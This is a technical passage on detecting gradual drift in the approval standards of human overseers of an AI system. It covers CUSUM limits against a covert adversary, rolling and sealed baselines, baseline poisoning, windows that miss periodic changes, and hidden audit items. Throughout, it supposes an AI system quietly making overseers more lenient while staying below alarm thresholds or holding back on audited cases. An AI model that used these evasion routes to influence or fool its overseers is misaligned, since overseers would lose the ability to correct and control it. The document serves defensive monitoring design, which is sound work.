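For a change of fixed and known size, no monitor with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than a CUSUM. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For a constant shift of one standard error (2.3 points in the example), making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five months to the average delay.

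This result assumes that whoever causes the change doesn't adapt it to the monitor. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, drop that assumption. Their adversary chooses a smaller change when false alarms are rarer. They start from two exact formulas for a CUSUM that observes a process continuously. Write γ for the false-alarm interval, μ for the size of the change in standard deviations, and h for the alarm threshold. Then

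γ = (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1).

If μ stays fixed while γ grows, the delay is close to (2/μ²) × log(γμ²), so it grows only logarithmically with γ. But if μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, the threshold h settles at a constant and the delay grows in proportion to γ. When μ equals 1/√γ, the delay is 0.563γ. When μ shrinks faster than 1/√γ, the delay approaches γ, so the monitor raises an alarm no sooner than it would by chance.

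Ramtin and his colleagues call an adversary covert when the delay grows in proportion to γ. Their paper *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) proves the corresponding result for separate observations, a setting closer to a series of monthly approval rates. The adversary knows γ and picks one new distribution, which then stays fixed. They show that the result holds for changes in the mean or variance of normally distributed observations and in the mean of exponentially distributed ones.

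A covert adversary may do little harm if the change it makes is tiny. The 2025 paper defines damage as the size of the change multiplied by the average delay. Large changes do a lot of harm per month but end quickly, while very small ones last longer but do little harm per month. Damage is greatest for a change of intermediate size, proportional to 1/√γ, and this maximum damage is proportional to √γ.

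The formulas can be applied to the running example as an approximation. The table below assumes 10,000 requests a month, a false-alarm interval of 370 months, and the best possible monitor for each shift:

| Constant shift | Average delay | Extra approvals before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 8 months | 1,900 |
| 0.4 points | 7 years | 3,400 |
| 0.12 points | 17 years | 2,500 |
| 0.01 points | 29 years | 350 |

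A constant shift can produce at most about 3,400 extra approvals against a monitor tuned to find it. A real monitor would allow somewhat more, because its designer doesn't know the size of the shift in advance. The designer can reduce this maximum by collecting more verdicts (four times as many would halve it) or by accepting more false alarms. Making false alarms four times rarer doubles the maximum. It is therefore a mistake to treat a longer interval between false alarms as harmless when someone might adapt to it, even though it hardly delays the discovery of large changes.

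How much this matters depends on how harm grows with the shift. The 2026 paper defines the damage per period more generally, as a function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from observations. For a small change in the mean, the divergence is proportional to the square of the change. If the damage per period is proportional to the square root of the divergence, it is therefore proportional to the change itself, which gives the same √γ as before. But extra approvals may not be equally harmful, since a slightly lenient overseer may let through only harmless borderline cases, while a very lenient one approves something dangerous. If harm grew with the shift to the power of 1.5, for example, the maximum damage would grow only with the fourth root of γ, and an adversary would gain less by keeping the shift small.

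The word "drift" in this literature can mislead someone designing a monitor for overseers. In the 2025 paper, the running sum of the observations drifts, while the observations themselves have a constant bias from the moment of the change. This corresponds to overseers whose standard shifts once and then stays there, not to a standard that moves a little further each month.

An accumulating shift is easier to find than a constant bias that starts at the same size. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) develops the theory for changes that grow or fade, using the early phase of a pandemic wave as its main example. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest achievable detection delay is roughly the time the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all observations since the change, takes to reach the logarithm of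 the time between false alarms.

For a steady drift of d a month, the sum after T months is about nd²T³/(6s²), so it grows with T³, as in the trend test. With a false-alarm interval of 370 months, the sum reaches the logarithm of that interval after about 9 months for a drift of 0.5 points a month and about 42 months for 0.05 points. This is only approximate at such a short interval, but the times are close to the 8 and 38 months calculated earlier, which suggests that no other method would be much better than the trend test.

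When d is fixed, the delay is proportional to the cube root of log γ, so as γ grows, the monitor detects an accumulating shift sooner than a constant one. An adversary could slow the drift as γ increased, just as it could choose a smaller bias. If the drift were slow enough for the delay to be proportional to γ, the formulas above imply that the final shift would shrink in proportion to 1/√γ, while the total number of extra approvals would grow in proportion to √γ. This is the same pattern as for a constant bias. The organisation can limit how lenient its overseers become, but a small shift that lasts for decades can still lead to many extra approvals.

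Liang and colleagues also identify a kind of change that is very hard for any monitor to detect: a shift that fades so quickly that the total evidence grows only with the logarithm of time. In an overseer, this would be a temporary disturbance that mostly corrects itself, and the harm done each month would shrink along with the new evidence.

It is unclear whether any AI system could do what these theorems assume, which is to know the false-alarm interval and control the average verdict of a group of people to within a fraction of a point. The organisation can make the interval harder to know. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests that a defender periodically choose a new interval at random. Some periods then have few false alarms, while stricter periods leave less room for a hidden attack but require extra investigations.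 Random changes would not help detect an influence too small to be noticed even at the strictest setting.

### Testing a monitor with simulated drift

The calculations above depend on assumptions that real verdicts won't quite satisfy, so the organisation should also test its monitor. It can simulate shifts and count how many the monitor detects, but the result will depend mostly on which shifts the tester chose.

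In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) tested a detector at a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. They falsified the readings of an acidity sensor and tampered with a pump. The detector caught every attack, but they had only tried attacks that were easy to detect. So they assumed a stronger attacker, who knew the detector's model, method and threshold and always stayed just below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% by definition for every detector, so the rate can't be used to tell a good detector from a bad one.

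They proposed instead measuring how much an attacker could achieve undetected. For each threshold, the tester finds the largest deviation per unit of time that an attack can cause without an alarm, and plots it against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows a smaller deviation per unit of time at the same false-alarm interval.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a water tank overflow by reporting a level lower than the real one. An error of 0.3 metres was enough to spill water. A detector that checked each reading separately could prevent a spill only if its operators tolerated many false alarms. A CUSUM could prevent one with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. A CUSUM has the same advantage over single-month comparisons in the running example, although the time scale is very different.

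An organisation can adapt this method to overseers as follows:

1. Take recorded verdicts on comparable cases from a period before the overseers had any contact with the AI system. Draw from them at random to create many artificial histories of several years each.
2. Run the monitor on these histories without any changes, and measure the average time between alarms.
3. Add a drift by turning a growing share of rejections into approvals. To raise the approval rate from 30% to 34%, for example, turn 5.7% of the rejections into approvals.
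4. Record how large the shift has become when the monitor raises its first alarm after the drift begins.
5. Repeat this for fast and slow drifts, for shifts that stop at a plateau, and for several thresholds.

Some artificial histories will avoid an alarm for a long time by chance, so "the largest undetected shift" needs a stated probability of detection. The organisation might report the size the shift had reached when the monitor had raised an alarm in 90% of the histories. If fewer than 90% produce an alarm within the period tested, it should report that the monitor can't reliably find that kind of influence, and give the size of the shift at the end of the period.

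Urbina and colleagues measure the deviation per minute because a water plant can become unsafe within minutes. They expect designers to substitute a measure of harm that suits their own system, such as the final deviation or the sum of all deviations. For overseers, the total shift and the number of extra approvals before an alarm are more informative than the deviation per minute.

The drift should start at different points in the histories, as the criticism by Knoth and colleagues implies. A test in which overseers always begin to drift in the first month would unfairly favour the trend test over the CUSUM. To compare two monitors fairly, the tester should first set their thresholds to give equal false-alarm intervals, as *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) also recommends.

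The result also depends on which rejections the tester changes. Real leniency will probably affect borderline cases first. If those cases are rare among the audit items, changing rejections at random will make the monitor look better than it is. A tester with several ratings of each case could instead change the verdicts in cases where overseers disagreed most.

False alarms are harder to measure than the theory suggests. Urbina and colleagues divide the length of an attack-free recording by the number of alarms in it. They consider real operating data the best source for this and simulation better suited to trying out attacks. But an overseer monitor that averages one false alarm every 31 years will probably raise none in two years of records. Two years without an alarm are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with an interval as short as eight months. Artificial histories can extend the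 record, but they will lack the busy periods and staff changes that cause many real false alarms if the tester creates them by shuffling individual verdicts. Drawing whole months at a time preserves more of this variation. An organisation that monitors fifty classes of request can also pool their records. Two years then provide 1,200 monthly comparisons, in which the original monitor should raise about three false alarms. If it raises fifteen, the overseers' verdicts vary more than the calculation assumed, and the smallest shift the monitor can detect is larger than calculated.

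## Choosing and keeping the reference baseline

The calculations above assumed that the organisation knows its baseline exactly and never changes it. In practice, the organisation estimates the baseline from a limited number of verdicts, and has good reasons to update it as policies change and new kinds of request appear. Verdicts from three years ago may also no longer seem relevant. A rolling baseline stays up to date, but it moves along with the overseers, so it can hide the slow shift the organisation is looking for.

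### How a rolling baseline hides drift

Suppose the organisation compares each month's approval rate with the previous month's. Both rates contain chance variation, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.3, or 3.2 points. A drift of half a point a month is only 0.15 of that standard error. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors, this drift raises the chance of an alarm in any one month from 0.27% to 0.30%. After two years, the overseers' approval rate has shifted by 12 points, and the chance that the monitor has raised at least one alarm is about 7%, compared with about 6% if their standards hadn't changed.

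Waiting longer doesn't help, because the expected difference between neighbouring months stays at half a point however far the overseers have moved.

Longer windows do help. If the monitor compares the average of the last w months with the average of the w months before them, a drift of d a month produces a difference of d × w, while the standard error falls to 2.3 × √(2/w) points. The slowest drift the monitor can find is therefore proportional to 1/w^1.5:

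| Length of each window | Difference produced by a drift of 0.5 points a month | The same in standard errors | Drift with an even chance of an alarm at one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 points | 0.15 | 9.7 points a month |
| 3 months | 1.5 points | 0.8 | 1.9 points a month |
| 6 months | 3 points | 2.3 | 0.7 points a month |
| 12 months | 6 points | 6.4 | 0.23 points a month |
| 24 months | 12 points | 18 | 0.08 points a month |

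Comparing the latest 12 months with the previous 12 would almost certainly find the drift that the month-by-month comparison missed, although it needs two years of records first. But a rolling baseline limits only how fast overseers can drift without an alarm, so a slower drift could still continue for a very long time. At a tenth of a point a month, the 12-month comparison has about a 4% chance of raising an alarm at any one check, and the overseers will have shifted by 12 points after ten years. The trend test described earlier has an even chance of finding that drift within two years, when the shift is 2.4 points, because its baseline is fixed.

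### Changes that windows miss even with unlimited data

More verdicts would reduce the chance variation in all of these comparisons. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, asked what a monitor would still miss if it had so many observations that chance variation disappeared and any difference at all between two windows raised an alarm. They proved that the answer depends on which windows the monitor compares. For three common choices, it would miss the following:

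| Windows compared | Changes that remain invisible | Example with approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring sliding windows of equal length | A pattern that repeats exactly, with a period equal to the window length | With 12-month windows, a rate that rises every spring and falls back every autumn |
| A fixed reference window and a sliding window | After the reference period, a pattern that repeats with a period equal to the length of the sliding window and has the same average as the reference | With a reference of 30% and a 12-month sliding window, a rate that swings between 27% and 33% every year |
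| A growing reference window, containing everything so far, and a sliding window | Any change during the initial reference period, as long as the rate then stays constant at that period's average | A rate that rises from 28% to 32% while the organisation collects its baseline, then stays at 30% |

The table does not include steady one-way drift, which sliding windows miss only because samples are finite. With unlimited verdicts, even the month-by-month comparison would detect it, since each month would be visibly higher than the one before. The designer can therefore detect steady drift by collecting more verdicts or lengthening the windows, but more verdicts would not reveal the patterns in the table.

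According to the theory, a combination of monitors misses only the changes that every one of them misses. Sliding windows miss only repeating patterns, and a growing reference misses only changes that end in a constant rate. A repeating pattern that ends in a constant rate must have been constant throughout, so with unlimited data, a monitor that used both methods would miss no changes. Two pairs of sliding windows can also complement each other if their lengths have no common factor. For example, monthly rates that repeat every 5 months and also every 12 months must be the same every month.

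Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 observations. They used sliding windows of 100 observations and ran each combination 500 times. The results matched the predictions in all but one case. A fixed reference of 100 observations missed a repeating pattern, while a reference of 150 found it, because one and a half cycles have a different average from a whole one.

An organisation may or may not want to detect a repeating pattern, depending on what causes the pattern. In a second experiment, the researchers looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows, the detector picked out weekends. With one-week windows, it mostly picked out the leak. The designer of an overseer monitor could likewise use 12-month windows to ignore a busy season that makes reviewers hasty every December.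 The monitor would then also miss any influence that followed the same calendar, which is a reason to run at least one comparison with a different window length.

A monitor can miss a change in two other ways. If it analyses data only in blocks, it can miss any change that averages out within a block, so a monthly approval count can't show that overseers are strict at the start of each month and lenient at the end. The quantity it measures may also stay the same when behaviour changes. Hinder and colleagues describe tests that examine each feature of the data separately and so miss a change in how the features are correlated. Similarly, overseers' total approval rate could stay at 30% while they become more lenient about server access and stricter about spelling corrections. An organisation can avoid this by keeping a separate baseline for each important class of request.

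### How a self-updating baseline can learn the drift

Many monitoring systems learn what is normal from the data they monitor, adding new data to their reference after each period without an alarm. This saves work when normal behaviour changes for innocent reasons, but anyone who can influence the data can also influence the reference, which security researchers call poisoning.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that learned a large computer network's normal traffic from one week of data and used it to look for attacks in the next. With clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Contaminating a single week's data raised this to as much as 24%, and three weeks of gradually increasing contamination raised it to about 50%. The contamination had shifted the detector's baseline, so it missed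 attacks that were still just as unusual compared with the original traffic.

The same group evaluated poisoning further and developed a defence in *Antidote* (2009). *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a more robust way of estimating normal traffic made the detector resilient to poisoning and gave it far fewer false alarms when the data was contaminated. Robust estimates limit the effect of unusual observations. They would help less in monitoring an overseer if the drift is slow, because no single month's verdicts would look unusual.

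In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov calculated how far someone can move a self-updating baseline. Their detector keeps the average of past cases and raises an alarm for any case more than a fixed distance from it. A case that raises no alarm becomes part of the average and moves it slightly toward that case.

Suppose the average starts with n cases, and an attacker then adds i cases, each as influential as it can be without raising an alarm. If the detector never discards anything, each new case has less weight than the last, and the average moves by at most

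ln(1 + i/n)

times the alarm distance. If the detector keeps only n cases and discards an old one for each new one, every new case has the same weight, and the average moves by

i/n

times the alarm distance. To move the average by five alarm distances, the attacker needs 5n cases against the fixed-size window and at least 147n against the detector that keeps everything. Kloft and Laskov also tried different rules for which old case to discard, such as the oldest, a random one or the one most similar to the new case. The average still moved in proportion to the number of added cases under every rule.

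Keeping everything has a price, which is that the detector also adapts very slowly when normal behaviour really does change. Kloft and Laskov therefore looked at limits on the attacker instead. If an attacker controls at most a share ν of the new cases, and the remaining cases stay centred where they began, the expected movement never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

alarm distances, however long the attack lasts. That is a quarter of an alarm distance for a share of 20%, one alarm distance for 50% and four for 80%. The proof assumes that the detector always accepts innocent cases, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial" and drop in a later part of their analysis. They also found that an attack makes much less progress if the detector stops learning when its false alarms become too frequent.

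In the running example, the equivalent would be a baseline that averages the previous 12 months. If overseers drift by half a point a month, the latest month is always about 3.3 points above that average. This is 1.4 standard errors, which gives a 5% chance of an alarm in any month, and the chance is no higher in the fourth year than in the second. Ordinary habituation would have this effect even if nobody attacked the baseline.

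Limiting the share of verdicts that come from exposed overseers could protect a self-updating baseline. Suppose they supply a fifth of the verdicts, and people or models outside the AI system's influence supply the rest. With an alarm distance of 6.9 points, the exposed overseers can then move the baseline by at most about 1.7 points, by the formula. If they supply four fifths, the maximum is 28 points, which is too large to be useful. If they supply every verdict, there is no maximum. The figures are only rough guides, because the theorem concerns individual cases and not monthly approval rates.

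### When the drift responds to the monitor

Concept drift is a change in the distribution of streaming data over time. The usual response is to detect the change and retrain the system on recent data, on the assumption that the world has changed and the system should adapt. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argue that this assumption fails when an adversary causes the drift, for instance by changing malicious web pages until a filter accepts them. They say this kind of drift differs from ordinary drift in three ways: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the particular filter in use, and its purpose is to make that filter fail.

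Each kind of request needs its own baseline, because an AI system might make an overseer more lenient about one kind without changing its verdicts on the others. A five-point shift in the approval rate for a fifth of the audit items would also move the total rate by only one point. If the change depends on the monitor in use, a monitor's good record against past drift doesn't guarantee that it will detect future drift. Retraining on recent data would be the wrong response to such drift, because it would turn the influenced verdicts into the new reference.

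Sethi and Kantardzic's defence uses two models that judge each case from different information. The first makes the decisions users see, while the second stays hidden, and the system tracks how often the two disagree. An adversary who learns to get past the first model gets no feedback from the second, so disagreement should rise during an attack. When it does, people label some recent cases, and the system retrains only if the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen.

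They tested this on four datasets, including one of phishing pages and one of mouse movements by humans and bots. When they simulated a single attack on each, the detector with a hidden model caught all four, while one that wasn't designed for adversaries caught none. People had to label at most 5% of the cases for the hidden-model version. With five attacks in a row on each dataset, the detector not designed for adversaries signalled only four drifts across the twenty attacks. The hidden-model version signalled five to seven per dataset, including a few false alarms.

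These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated attacks that began at a definite moment and in which accuracy fell quickly. The results don't show that disagreement would reveal a drift of half a point a month. The hidden model also helps only if the adversary can't learn about it indirectly. Sethi and Kantardzic found that accuracy was slightly higher when they redistributed the information between the two models after each attack, but they warn that this could gradually reveal what the hidden model relies on. Similarly, an organisation that uses its baseline cases to train new reviewers reveals part of its reference.

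An adversary could also try to cause alarms instead of avoiding them. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that false data can make a system adapt to a change that never happened, or prevent it from adapting to a real one. They also argue that existing detectors can't tell malicious changes from valid ones, because they measure only how much the data differ. An overseer monitor would face a similar danger if it reset its baseline after each alarm. Influence that moved verdicts quickly would trigger the alarm, and the shifted verdicts would then become the new baseline.

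Their own detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct typical cases and raises an alarm when the trend in its errors changes. It gives little weight to cases that look corrupted. They compared it with five established detectors on 12 data streams, randomly changing the labels of up to a quarter of the cases. A classifier that relied on their detector showed no sharp fall in accuracy on any stream, while the other detectors began to fail as the corruption increased.

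This success probably would not carry over to overseers. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that malicious cases usually make up a small part of the stream, so the sound majority shows what normal looks like. But exposure to an AI system could affect every verdict, and a slightly lenient approval doesn't look corrupted. The more useful lesson is that an alarm should lead to an investigation of its cause, and that the baseline should not move until that investigation is complete.

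### A 2026 study of gradual drift in simulated robots

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) directly tested detection of gradual drift, but in robots rather than overseers. Four simulated robots learned to move, and a separate model for each learned to predict the robot's next observation. After 300 steps of normal operation, Hong added a growing error to each robot's observations for up to 700 more steps. Three types of detector checked for unusual prediction errors.

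For all four robots, the share of episodes in which a detector raised an alarm rose from about 0% to about 100% as the drift rate increased over a narrow range. The detectors used a baseline from before the drift, and slower drift had only 700 steps to accumulate. With more time, it might also have crossed the threshold, as it does in the calculations for a fixed baseline. So although Hong describes slower drift as absorbed into normal variation, the experiment doesn't show that there is a drift rate below which a monitor will never raise an alarm.

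Hong also tried an error that rose and fell in regular cycles and averaged zero. No detector found it at any intensity. Even a detector that did no averaging over time missed it, so Hong concludes that the cycle left no trace in the prediction errors. But growing errors may have been easier to detect partly because of their size. At the same intensity setting, a growing error could become 700 times as large as the peak of a cyclical one.

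The thresholds didn't transfer well between robots. For most of the robots, a simple formula accurately predicted the threshold from the detector's settings, but a single formula for all four explained less than half of the variation. One robot's detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. Another robot usually fell over before any detector had enough evidence to respond. These results support testing each monitor on the organisation's own verdicts and being wary of a threshold that worked elsewhere.

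The study is weak evidence about overseers because it is a single-author preprint under review and the robots' observations have little in common with human judgment. However, its result for cyclical drift fits the more general theory that some patterns of change can remain invisible.

### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline doesn't move with the overseers, but any error in it is permanent. If overseers really approve 30% of the audit items and the baseline sample happens to give 31%, every later comparison is off by one percentage point, no matter how many later verdicts are collected.

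With m verdicts in the baseline and n recent ones, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(1/m + 1/n),

where s is 45.8 points, as before. As n grows, the second term disappears and the first remains. For a baseline of 2,400 verdicts, or six months of audit items, the standard error can never fall below 45.8/√2,400 = 0.94 points. At three standard errors, the threshold can never be lower than 2.8 points, however long the monitoring lasts:

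| Verdicts in the baseline | Lowest possible threshold | Threshold after two years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 1,200 | 4.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 2,400 | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 4,800 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 9,600 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

If the baseline were known exactly, the threshold after two years would be 1.4 points. An organisation with a baseline of 2,400 verdicts therefore has less than half the sensitivity calculated earlier, and collecting more audit items later would barely improve it.

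The floor applies to each baseline separately. If the 2,400 verdicts cover four classes of request equally, each class has 600 and a floor of 5.6 points. Because splitting the verdicts raises the floor, the organisation should reserve the separate baselines recommended above for classes in which a shift would do real harm.

This limit applies less to drift that continues, because later verdicts show an upward trend even if the starting point is uncertain. A shift that occurs soon after deployment and then stops leaves no such trend, so the baseline is the only evidence that overseers ever judged differently.

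An inaccurate baseline also distorts a CUSUM, because the CUSUM adds the same error to its tally every month. The CUSUM in the earlier example produced a false alarm about once in 30 years. If the baseline estimate is one standard error (0.94 points) too low, the CUSUM produces a false alarm about every four and a half years. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the CUSUM takes about 20 months to detect a real shift of 2.5 points, instead of nine. About one baseline in three has an error at least this large.

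A baseline can also become outdated. One from before a policy change reflects a standard that overseers are no longer supposed to apply, and its cases may not include the kinds of request that now matter most. If an organisation never updates its baseline, its measurements may be very reliable but will eventually be irrelevant.

Updating the baseline can hide a slow shift in the overseers' verdicts. If the organisation replaces its baseline every year and misses a three-point shift in the same direction each time, the verdicts will have moved by 15 points after five years without exceeding any year's threshold. To avoid this, it can have overseers judge the old and new sets of cases during the same period, which shows how much of the difference in verdicts comes from the cases. With 2,400 verdicts on each set, this comparison has a standard error of 1.3 points, which accumulates to about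 3 points after five updates. Even a nine-point shift since the beginning would then be hard to distinguish from chance, so updates should be rare.

### A procedure for keeping the baseline

1. Size the baseline before the AI system goes into use. The organisation should first decide on the smallest shift it must be able to find. For a 90% chance of finding a shift of D points with a threshold of three standard errors, the baseline needs at least (4.28 × 45.8/D)² verdicts, which is about 2,400 for four points and 9,600 for two. These are minimums, because they assume an unlimited number of later verdicts. With equal numbers before and after, both need to be twice as large. The overseers should give these verdicts before they have any contact with the system, since a later baseline would already include part of the shift. It is also better to spread the work over several months. If overseers'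 standards vary by one point from month to month for unrelated reasons, a baseline of 2,400 verdicts has a floor of 4.1 points when it comes from a single month and 3.1 when it comes from six.

2. Seal it. The organisation should store the cases, the verdicts, the instructions that overseers followed and the dates, and give nobody the ability to change them unnoticed. The AI system and the team responsible for its performance should have no access. Kloft and Laskov follow the rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret, and assume that an attacker knows exactly what the detector has learned. By the same reasoning, the baseline should remain trustworthy even if somebody finds out what it contains, so preventing changes matters more than secrecy. If the overseer is an AI model, the organisation should store that version of the model with the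 baseline.

3. Compare at several time lags. Each month, the monitor could compare the latest month with the one before, the last 5 months with the previous 5, the last 12 with the previous 12, and all recent verdicts with the sealed baseline. The short comparisons find sudden changes and show when they happened, while the sealed baseline finds slow ones. Four comparisons also create more opportunities for false alarms. At three standard errors each, the chance of one in a given month could be as high as 1.1%. Raising each threshold to 3.4 standard errors brings the total back to at most 0.27%.

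4. Record and justify every update. An acceptable reason is one that would exist without the monitor, such as a new policy or a new type of request. A long period without alarms isn't a reason, and neither is an alarm that nobody has explained. The record should name the person who approved the update, who shouldn't be one of the exposed overseers or responsible for the AI system's approval rate. It should also state the estimated shift up to that date, with its margin of error, and add it to a running total since the first baseline. The organisation should keep the old baseline and, for as long as the old cases remain usable, continue to compare new verdicts with it.

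## Hidden audit items

To compare overseers with a sealed baseline, an organisation needs new verdicts on comparable cases that the overseers treat like any others. It can't announce the test, because people tend to do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. An overseer who recognised audit items might apply the baseline standard to them and a drifted standard to everything else.

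In the running example, overseers judge 10,000 ordinary requests and 400 hidden audit items a month, so about 4% of their cases are audits. Exam boards, airports and forensic laboratories use hidden cases at similar rates.

### How other fields use hidden cases

Companies that mark school examinations use "validity responses", which are students' answers that experts have already scored. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to such answers in an American English assessment. These made up 5% of the answers scored, and the software mixed them in inconspicuously. On a scale from 0 to 2, raters differed from the experts by 0.15 points on average. Individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day, but the group's accuracy didn't noticeably change over time.

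This is only mildly reassuring about background drift. Raters gave these scores an average of just 16 days after they started. Palermo also measured the size of each error but not its direction, so raters who began slightly too strict and ended too lenient by the same amount would have shown no change.

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether security screeners notice them. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years at an airport with a rate of 2.9%. Screeners who detected more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But screeners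 caught only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected items, which suggests the projections were too easy.

The detection rate for projected items also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at their job or more familiar with the pictures. By a rough count, a typical screener saw any given object only once or twice a year, so memory isn't an obvious explanation, though it remains possible.

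The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, tests its analysts with invented cases submitted through the police evidence system. By 2018 it aimed to have these cases make up 5% of monthly casework in each discipline. By the end of that year, analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. In 2024 the center submitted 350 cases across seven sections, according to its *Board Packet 03.13.26* (2026).

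*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) examined 51 of Houston's firearms cases. Examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of comparisons, including 74% of those in which the items came from different guns. This isn't evidence of poor work, because the laboratory chose difficult cases on purpose and counts a technically sound "inconclusive" as satisfactory. However, examiners could have become steadily more reluctant to reach a conclusion without any errors appearing in their record.

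### Choosing the cases and their reference verdicts

The organisation should first define the standard it wants to track, such as the share of requests for server access that overseers approve under a particular policy. If overseers can also escalate a request or ask for more information, the organisation should count those answers separately, as Houston's "inconclusive" results illustrate.

A set of hidden audit items needs cases that overseers should approve as well as cases they should reject. The airport system in Buser's study recorded only whether screeners caught projected threats, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. Houston's blind blood-alcohol tests avoided this problem by including cases with no alcohol. There were 89 of these among the 317 blind cases, and analysts reported all 89 correctly, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control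 Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*.

Borderline cases are the most informative. If a shift raises the log-odds of approval by the same small amount for every case, the approval rate p changes in proportion to p(1 − p), while the standard deviation of a single verdict is √(p(1 − p)). The number of verdicts needed to detect the shift is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). Cases that overseers approve 2% of the time need about 13 times as many verdicts as cases they approve half the time. Some clear-cut cases still belong in the set, because an overseer who starts to approve plainly dangerous requests is a more urgent problem than one who has become lenient about borderline ones.

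The cases should come from real traffic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. So an insertion method that works for one type of case may fail badly for another.

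The organisation then needs to collect reference verdicts before exposure begins, as many as already calculated for the baseline. Expert scores like those used in examination marking show whether overseers are right, but detecting a shift requires the overseers' own earlier verdicts. The verdicts the organisation uses to select cases shouldn't also serve as the baseline. If it selects cases because their first three reviewers all rejected them, other overseers will later approve some of them, which will look like growing leniency even if nobody's standard has changed.

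### Random insertion and secrecy

A simple method is to give every place in the queue the same independent chance, such as 4%, of holding an audit item. With about 10,000 places, the monthly number of items would usually be between 360 and 440, so the standard error would stay between 2.2 and 2.4 points. Inserting exactly one item in every 25 cases would be worse, because an overseer who spotted it would know that the other 24 were genuine. The organisation can also vary the rate from week to week, say between 2% and 6%, so that nobody can work out how many items remain.

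Random selection matters even more if the AI system might be influencing overseers deliberately. If the system can't predict which cases the organisation will audit, it can't hold back on those cases alone, so it will influence audited verdicts as much, on average, as ordinary ones. To keep its influence out of the audit results, it would have to hold back on every case, which is what the organisation wants.

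Hidden audit items work only if the AI system handles them in the usual way. Some influence changes an overseer's general standard and would affect verdicts on any case. But the system can also influence a verdict through the argument it attaches to a request, and an audit item without such an argument wouldn't measure that effect.

The organisation should withhold audit results from both the overseers and the AI system. Airport systems tell screeners immediately when they have caught a projected image, which may motivate them but also identifies every test they catch. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, so screeners have a reason to learn what the tests look like. Feedback alone can also shift standards, as Lyu and colleagues found with coloured dots. The organisation should exclude audit verdicts from the AI system's training data and from any reports its developers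 use to increase approvals.

An approved audit request must have no real effect, so the software has to intercept it without the overseer noticing. Overseers may also contact the person who supposedly made the request. Houston's staff submit requests in the names of police officers who have agreed to this, and tell the officer about each one so that he or she doesn't reveal the test if an analyst calls.

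### When overseers recognise the items

Suppose overseers recognise a share r of the audit items and judge those by their old standard. If their standard has really shifted by D points, the audit will measure only

(1 − r) × D.

Because the number of verdicts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r)²:

| Share of items recognised | Measured shift when the real shift is 10 points | Verdicts needed, compared with no recognition |
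|---|---|---|
| 6% (all of Houston's blind cases) | 9.4 points | 1.1 times as many |
| 11% (Houston's drug cases) | 8.9 points | 1.3 times as many |
| 34% (if screeners recognised every unrealistic image) | 6.6 points | 2.3 times as many |
| 50% | 5 points | 4 times as many |
| 90% | 1 point | 100 times as many |

In the running example, a 10-point shift would normally exceed the 6.9-point threshold, but overseers who recognised half the items would appear to have shifted by only 5 points. The organisation would need 1,600 items a month to make up for this. It would also need four times as many baseline verdicts, and it can't collect those after exposure has begun.

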